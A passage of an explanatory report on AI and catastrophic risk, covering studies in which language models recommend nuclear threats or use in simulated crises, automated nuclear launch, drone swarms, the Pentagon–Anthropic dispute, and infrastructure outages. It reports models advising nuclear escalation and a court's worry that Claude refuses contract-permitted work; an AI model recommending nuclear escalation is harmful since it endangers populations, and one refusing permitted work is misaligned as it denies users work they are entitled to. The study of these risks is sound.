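*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models by asking them for advice, without giving them a game to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. A model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country was seeking advice, shuffled the order of the answers and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses.

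Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, with no earlier humiliations, no final turn and no territory to win back. Neither study alone is enough to call GPT-5.2 hawkish or peaceful.

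The answers were also inconsistent. All five responses to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official might see a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, while a colleague who asked the same question a minute later might not. Asking many times would reveal the inconsistency, but a consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

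The country a model advised affected its choices more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences that called the crisis a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

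Two studies found aggression in models that are now out of date. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it is not evidence about nuclear use.

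### From a game to a real crisis

Judging whether a model adds danger requires comparing it with human experts. If experienced officials would threaten nuclear force in 20% of Jensen's scenarios, a model that did so equally often would add no new danger. Neither Jensen nor Payne tested people, so their studies can't show whether AI advice is more warlike than the advice leaders already get.

The studies are more useful for comparing models and conditions. A buyer learns something about two models when they behave differently under the same instructions. If a deadline completely changes a model's behaviour, a safety test without deadlines is not enough. A defence ministry could use both findings without believing that the games resemble a real crisis.

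These simulations can't provide a probability of nuclear war, because the models had no families to lose, no allies to answer to and no officers who might refuse an order. Payne thinks the human taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models lack. He also suggests that the taboo may be weaker than it looks. It has held through every crisis between great powers so far, but that record covers only about 80 years.

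Other simulations had milder outcomes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes games in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Nuclear use tended to begin when a side was about to lose a conventional war, well before its survival was at stake, and exercises with human players showed the same tendency. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons when defeat was close, so that result may reflect how real crises unfold as well as the rules of the game.

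The literature lacks an experiment that gives officials advice from a model and measures whether their decisions change. Jensen and colleagues recommend this kind of research. A model that suggests making a nuclear threat might frighten a president into caution, or it might make the threat seem normal.

### Losing the ability to strike back

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, a crisis is more stable because neither can gain by striking first. Countries protect this capability by hiding some of their weapons, usually on submarines or trucks. AI could threaten it by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to find the hidden weapons.

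Finding most of them is not enough. Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |

Even at 99%, the attacker has a 45% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher, and one missile can destroy a city. Assuming independence is also generous to the attacker. If there is a 10% chance that decoys have fooled the whole tracking system, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however well it tracks real launchers. The attacker would also have to deal with submarines, and nobody has publicly shown that they can track all of a major rival's missile submarines at once. AI can also help a defender to hide and to design better decoys.

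The table also shows why the fear could arise suddenly. A small technical improvement, from 95% to 99%, raises the chance of a completely disarming strike from about one in 20 to more than one in two. The defender wouldn't know which figure was true and might start a preventive war without waiting to find out.

A frightened country has several less drastic options, but most of them carry their own dangers. It can build more weapons, which its rival will probably match. It can prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Or it can let junior officers or a machine retaliate if its leaders die. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the United States, China and Russia are already modernising their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, to close gaps they see in their deterrents. An AI breakthrough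 in tracking would add to this existing competition.

### Threats that carry themselves out

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect.

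They tested this on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

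In the first experiment, 800 citizens each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat, and 20% of them strongly opposed attacking the Russian forces, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. But the automated threat did not deter many people, as between 42% and 47% still supported an attack, depending on the version.

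In this experiment, participants who read the automated version were told that a computer would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens, left out that sentence to make the test harder. The third used the milder wording with 117 MPs, who read both the automated and non-automated versions in random order. This provides more information from a small group, but it also makes people more likely to notice the difference and react to it. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, summarising a later article by the two researchers, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), reports that MPs were about 9% more willing to back down from defending Estonia if the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence from the three experiments "somewhat inconsistent".

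The effect is moderate, and the scenario removes any doubt that the machine exists, which would probably be the biggest doubt in a real crisis. But a government might find even a moderate advantage tempting and could try to get one by bluffing. A real system would be extremely dangerous. In the earlier example, officers stopped 99 out of 100 false alarms. Without them, a system that raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 would have a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake during a 30-day crisis, 100 times the risk with the officers in place. An enemy could also try to hack the system.

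According to Fakti.bg, Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to negotiate a ban on automated launch and to strengthen their second-strike forces so that they have less reason to automate.

### Promises of human control

The most important promise so far came in November 2024, when US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, which would be hard to arrange because no country will readily show a rival the software in its nuclear command system.

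Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Their count includes Russia, but Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. They may disagree about how explicit a statement must be to count as a promise. That ambiguity is itself a weakness, given that Russia built Dead Hand.

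In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it, which suggests that an international ban would be difficult to achieve. Their votes don't prove that either government plans to automate its weapons, since they may simply not want the General Assembly to tell them how to run their arsenals.

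These promises mostly concern the decision to launch. A president who orders a strike because of a false AI warning or an unreliable model's advice has still kept the promise of human control. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that fear of AI launching weapons has distracted researchers and officials from more realistic threats, and this is a fair criticism of these commitments. A more useful agreement might require each country to test its warning systems against old false alarms, or to check any AI warning against a separate source before it reaches the leader.

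On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen after a three-way meeting. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) call the meeting unprecedented in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*. The declaration has four points and does not mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The fourth point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promises a dialogue between the three countries on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That dialogue could cover AI, but the declaration sets no date or agenda for it.

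## Could AI weapons used in war kill on a mass scale?

Armies already use AI in conventional war, mostly to find and hit particular targets, which is a long way from killing millions of people. AI could contribute to a catastrophe if someone sent huge swarms of cheap drones to kill civilians, if opposing automated forces escalated a fight faster than people could stop it, or if quicker targeting made an ordinary war much larger.

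### What armies already use

Some military software only proposes targets, and officers decide whether to strike. Some weapons steer themselves in the last stage of an attack, but a person chooses the target. An autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

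The best-known targeting software was used in Israel's wars in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year there, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts. Outsiders can't check Kochavi's figures or the army's denial.

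Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the American military confirmed using AI in the 2026 war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. The military's claim about human decisions is unverified. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude "in support of its bombing campaign". Support could mean anything from summarising documents to ranking targets.

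In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI in weapons is steering drones. Both sides jam radio signals, so a drone may lose contact with its operator before it reaches its target. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how software can then take over. The operator guides the drone to the right area, and if the link fails, the software compares camera images with stored examples, finds the target and steers the drone towards it. One expert told UNN that operators would remain necessary for some time, because a drone that flew 200 kilometres alone could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Russia uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, but their automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to the analyst Rob Lee in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

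Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, claims that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure is unverified, and it measures how common drones are, not how many use AI, since a person can fly a drone by hand until it explodes.

There is less evidence about weapons that choose targets on their own. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to do this. Many navies, for instance, have automatic cannons that shoot down incoming missiles. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. Israel used a swarm of drones in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify and strike targets, though this doesn't establish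 that the drones chose whom to attack. Maas and colleagues found it hard to tell whether any drone capable of full autonomy had fought autonomously in Ukraine, since video of an explosion doesn't show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

### Ten million drones

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made the swarm scenario famous in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones carrying explosives hunt people down. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, has estimated that such a drone might cost $100. If half the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the price, an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million.

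A success rate of 50% seems far too high against people who can shelter indoors. If one drone in ten kills one person, a million deaths would take ten million drones. The table shows how the total cost changes with the success rate, at Aguirre's price of $200 per drone including delivery.

| Share of drones that kill one person | Drones needed for a million deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
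| 10% | 10 million | $2 billion |
| 5% | 20 million | $4 billion |
| 1% | 100 million | $20 billion |

StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that in June 2026 Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops, though these figures are unverified. If a third of those troops died, that is one death for every 20 hits, and counting the drones that missed would lower the rate. Drones would probably kill unprepared civilians at a higher rate, because many of the Russian targets were presumably vehicles and equipment, and soldiers know how to take cover. One death per ten drones is therefore a reasonable guess for an attack on such civilians.

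Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones. They cited sales of around five million consumer drones in 2020 and a 2019 forecast that armies would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Drone use in the war in Ukraine has since exceeded that forecast. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, although that total seems to include decoys. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, most of them small. If he was right, Ukraine alone could make ten million in two and a half years, so production is no longer a strong reason to dismiss the scenario.

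Getting the drones to their victims would be harder. Small attack drones typically fly 10 or 20 kilometres, so lorries would have to carry them close to the people they were meant to kill. If a lorry held 1,000 drones, ten million would need 10,000 lorries. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries, and Zelensky said the operation had taken about 18 months to prepare.

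Long-range drones avoid this problem but cost more. Adevărul's *Războiul dronelor cu rază lungă* puts the price of Ukraine's FP-1 at about $75,000. If each drone killed one person, killing a million people would cost about $75 billion. According to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026), Zelensky wants to launch 1,000 long-range drones a day, up from just over 300. Even at that rate, launching a million would take almost three years.

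One death per drone is also much higher than the rate in Ukraine. The UN verified about 2,500 civilian deaths there in 2025 from weapons of every kind. A similar toll in 2026 would be fewer than one death for every 20 long-range drones, even if those drones caused every death. But Russia aims many of its drones at power stations and factories, so an attacker who only wanted to kill people could kill more per drone.

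Defences would stop some of the drones. In May 2026, Russia launched 8,100 long-range drones, and Ukraine's interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Russia then began using more jet-powered drones, and Ukraine shot down fewer. So defences can fall behind, but an attack that lasted months would give people time to shelter, leave, hang nets and jam signals.

People have killed on a mass scale without AI. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. For comparison, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 160,000 deaths from organised violence worldwide in 2024. A drone swarm would stand out more for how few people it took to operate than for how many it killed. Rwanda's organisers relied on a huge number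 of willing killers, but a government with enough drones might need only a few thousand technicians and drivers.

For this reason, the most plausible victims of a drone massacre are people their own government already controls. They would have no air defences, and lorries could carry the drones to every town. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as possible exceptions to their generally reassuring conclusion. They think terrorists would struggle to prepare a global attack unnoticed. A small swarm could still do great harm by carrying a chemical or biological weapon or by striking a nuclear power plant, but an attacker could do either without autonomous weapons.

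Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths within a few years, across several regions. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one in the near future, and that AI is much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. Their argument about production looks weaker than it did in 2023, but delivery and defence are still serious obstacles. For a state that wanted to destroy foreign cities, nuclear missiles would also be faster and harder to stop.

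### When automated forces fight each other

American regulators found that automated trading systems drove each other into the 2010 flash crash, which none of their owners wanted. One fund's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and prices collapsed. They recovered after a Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

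Two automated defence systems on either side of a border could get into a similar loop. Suppose one fires a single shot by mistake, and each side then responds within ten seconds with an attack 20% larger than the last. After five minutes, a single response would be about 240 shots. If each response were 20% smaller instead, the fight would end after about five shots in all. The outcome depends on how strongly each army tells its system to respond, and a more accurate system with the same instructions would escalate just as fast.

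Armies have made mistakes with automated systems, but there is no known case of such a loop. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and its operators shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain did not fire back because it was an ally of the United States.

An automated battle would be harder to stop than a stock market crash, but it would usually unfold more slowly. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, and in 2010 American exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards. Nobody can halt two hostile armies at once or reverse their attacks. But trades take a fraction of a second, while weapons have to travel and armies run out of them. A propeller-driven drone needs about an hour to fly 200 kilometres, which leaves time for people to talk by telephone. A ten-second loop is plausible only between forces that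 are very close, such as ships or border guns, and it would end when they ran out of ammunition.

A clash like this would therefore be more likely to kill hundreds or thousands of people than millions. It would become catastrophic if leaders mistook it for the start of a deliberate attack and responded with a larger one, possibly using nuclear weapons. Armies could reduce the danger by limiting how much ammunition a system can fire without permission, or by requiring it to pause after a few shots. Trump and Xi's understanding that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously would help only if it also covered the small exchanges of fire that might start the loop.

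### Faster targeting and larger wars

Faster targeting could increase deaths without any new kind of weapon. Air forces have often run short of targets before they ran short of bombs. If software can supply 100 targets a day, the remaining limits are ammunition and the time people take to approve each strike. Ten officers who each work ten hours a day can spend two hours reviewing each of 50 targets, but only six minutes on each of 1,000. More targets also mean more mistakes. If Lavender really marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it marked 3,700 by mistake, and strikes on them could also have killed their families and neighbours.

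AI could also make war less deadly for civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a machine doesn't panic, want revenge or need to shoot first to save itself, so it might hold fire when a frightened soldier would not. A drone with a small charge can also replace a bomb that would have destroyed a whole building. But a machine that often misidentifies targets can't provide these advantages reliably. The law of war also requires attackers to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be disproportionate, and a machine that can recognise a tank may still be unable to judge this.

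Greater precision may not save lives if it leads to more attacks. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes a month and each kills two civilians on average. If AI reduces that to one but the army carries out 3,000 strikes, civilian deaths rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. AI would reduce civilian deaths only if the army carried out fewer than 2,000 strikes a month. An army that wanted to kill civilians could also use AI's precise target recognition to find them.

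A larger ordinary war seems the most likely of the three routes to cause a million deaths, because it needs the fewest new developments. If StrategyPage's figures are right, drones could kill or wound a million soldiers in under three years in one war, even though people still fly many of them by hand. Maas and colleagues wouldn't call that a global catastrophe, since it would happen in one region, but a war between great powers could spread across several regions.

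### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can refuse to let an army use its AI for some of these purposes. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January 2026 it asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

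The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The terms he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the court documents. If Michael is right, the dispute affects a lot of ordinary military work as well as autonomous weapons.

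Anthropic has won one case and lost another because the government used two different laws. On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the first designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

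On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions. But according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges thought that because the company trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear the model would not do work the contract allowed.

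On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. It planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war.

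Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or safe, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Rivals that accept the Pentagon's terms can take that business, so one company's refusal does little to restrain the military. It would also do little to prevent a drone swarm, since a small drone can steer with a vision program much simpler than Claude.

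### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments could agree on limits that apply to every supplier. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on November 21, 2026, without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings. As a compromise, a group of government experts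 has two years to draft rules and recommend whether they should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are understandable. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference and now have a mandate to write one, but the countries that opposed a binding treaty can still block it in 2028.

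The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Such a ban would cover the swarm scenario without outlawing a ship's defences against missiles. It wouldn't cover software like Lavender, or drones that steer themselves towards a target a person chose. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce it, because a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. But a ban could make it harder for armies to buy such weapons openly or train soldiers to use them.

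Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, supported a call for negotiations. Opponents of landmines did something similar in the 1990s, after talks under the same 1980 convention failed to produce a total ban. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries best able to build ten million drones.

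## Could the world's computing infrastructure collapse?

Banks, hospitals, ports and power companies all depend on computing infrastructure, which consists of data centres, the networks that connect them, the software they run and the electricity that powers them. Malicious software that adapts as it spreads could make this infrastructure fail on a large scale, as could a war that destroyed data centres, cables or chip plants. It could also fail by accident through a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Malware outbreaks, accidents and attacks have all caused smaller failures in the past ten years, and in most cases the victims recovered within days.

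### How malicious software spreads

In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company to some of the world's largest businesses and wiped their computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall more than 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman said this would normally take at least six months, but CIO Dive reports that Maersk did it in 10 days. It also reports that Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20% while the company had essentially no working computers. Fortune (2018) puts Maersk's costs at up to $300 million. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too.

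A simple calculation shows when such a program keeps spreading. Suppose each infected machine reaches 20 others, 30% of machines run the flawed software, and half the attempts on those machines succeed. Each infected machine then infects

20 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 3

others. If each round takes an hour, one infection leads to about 14 million new ones in the fifteenth hour. If only 10% of machines run the flawed software, each infection causes just one more, and below that share the outbreak dies out. The last column of the table uses a standard model of epidemics to estimate how far the program would get if nobody intervened.

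| Share of machines that are vulnerable | New infections per infected machine | Share of vulnerable machines eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 94% |
| 20% | 2 | 80% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 10% or less | 1 or fewer | Almost none |

If engineers can fix 4% of all machines a day, they need five days to cut the vulnerable share from 30% to 10%. Software that adapts could find new flaws in the meantime. If it exposed another 2% of machines each day, the engineers would need ten days, and if it exposed another 4%, the vulnerable share would stay at 30%.

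An outbreak that spreads every hour would be over long before those five days had passed, so the most useful repairs are the ones people make before it starts. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread a month before NotPetya, used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many victims had not installed the update. Disconnecting infected machines also works. If someone disconnects a machine after a third of its 20 attempts, it infects only one other on average.

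The example makes spreading look easier than it is, because in it, any machine can reach any other. Many companies divide their networks into sections, so an outbreak can run out of machines to infect inside one office. Power stations often separate the computers that control machinery from the ones that handle email.

### One faulty update

An accident can affect many computers at once, without spreading from one to another, if a single company can reach them all. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends updates directly to its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent one that made Windows machines crash. According to SC Media, the update affected machines that were online during the 78 minutes between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC.

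Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many large organisations that run essential services use CrowdStrike. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some banks, ports and emergency services had trouble operating. TMTPost's *CrowdStrike CEO Says 97% of Sensors Affected by Outage Back Online* cites an estimate that the 500 largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

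CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but someone still had to go to each machine that had already crashed and repair it by hand. About 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again after five days, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports about 99% after ten.

The best evidence on how the outage affected patient care is *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), by Tully, Rao and colleagues. They scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and found disruptions at 759 (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical records and images, and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans can't show whether any patients died or whether staff found ways around the problem.

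### Why restarting can be harder than stopping

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other organisations and has 38% of the market, according to CBS News. It had a major outage in October 2025, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes how one small fault led to several others:

1. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, so nothing could connect to the database.
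2. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. Meanwhile, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost track of them, because it relied on the database.
3. That system tried to re-establish contact with all the servers at once. There were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish, and it had to start again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and admits it had no established procedure for recovering from it.
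4. Engineers got the system working by limiting new requests and restarting parts of it. But this left a backlog of network settings, which made healthy equipment look faulty, and automatic safeguards then took some of that equipment out of service.

Most services had recovered after about fourteen and a half hours, more than five times as long as it took to fix the original fault. The outage also revealed dependencies that customers couldn't have known about. For part of the night they couldn't report problems to AWS, and a defect in one data service blocked some users worldwide because the service needed to check their identities in Virginia.

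Actuarial Review reports estimates that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. The firm that made the estimates called the event "well within insurers' expectations", according to Carrier Management (2025). Nine days later, a configuration mistake disrupted part of Microsoft's cloud. The two companies control about half of the cloud market, so a simultaneous failure would be much worse than either outage. But if each cloud had one independent 14-hour outage a year, the two would overlap only about once in 300 years. A simultaneous collapse would almost certainly need a shared cause, such as an attack, a war, a flaw in software they both use or a power failure.

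Electricity grids can also be hard to restart. Many power stations need electricity from outside to start up. After a blackout, engineers begin with the few that don't, often hydroelectric ones, and reconnect the rest gradually, because the grid will fail again if supply and demand get too far apart. They need to talk to each other while they do this, but phone masts may have only a few hours of battery power. Data centres have diesel generators, but these need fuel deliveries, which depend on working pumps, phones and payments. After Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on April 28, 2025, engineers restored most of it by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco, but neighbouring countries couldn't provide this help after a worldwide blackout.

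### Data centres as military targets

On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

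AWS divides each region into zones, which The Record describes as physically separate data centres with independent power. This protects customers from a fire or a power cut in one zone, but an enemy can attack several. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones on the same day. After AWS lost one zone in Bahrain in March, it told customers to move, and most had moved before it lost a second in April.

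In September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its UAE zones (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Customers who had no copies elsewhere lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). AWS has given no date for full recovery. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground sites.

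These strikes did far more lasting damage than NotPetya or the CrowdStrike update, but only in two small countries. The world has more than 1,000 very large data centres. A war between great powers could destroy many of them, though the loss of computing might not be the worst effect of such a war.

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. When a volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut the only international cable to Tonga, in the South Pacific, the repair took five weeks. Most large countries have many cables and can reroute data if one is cut, so an enemy trying to isolate such a country would have to cut many cables and keep repair ships away.

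Losing chip plants would take longer to have an effect, because existing computers would keep working. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and a destroyed plant would take years to replace. If companies normally replace a sixth of their servers each year, then after three years without new chips, half of the servers would be older than their owners had planned, though many of those would still run. There would be a long and expensive shortage, which would especially hurt AI development.

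### Why the damage did not last

None of these events led to a lasting global collapse, partly because most of the world's computers were unaffected. Maersk could still buy new PCs, and CrowdStrike's customers could still phone their engineers. Except in the Gulf, the hardware also survived, so people could reinstall the software, though they needed clean copies to do that. By luck, an essential record of Maersk's network survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before NotPetya arrived.

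People could also do some of the work by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and had the power back on within about six hours by switching it on manually.

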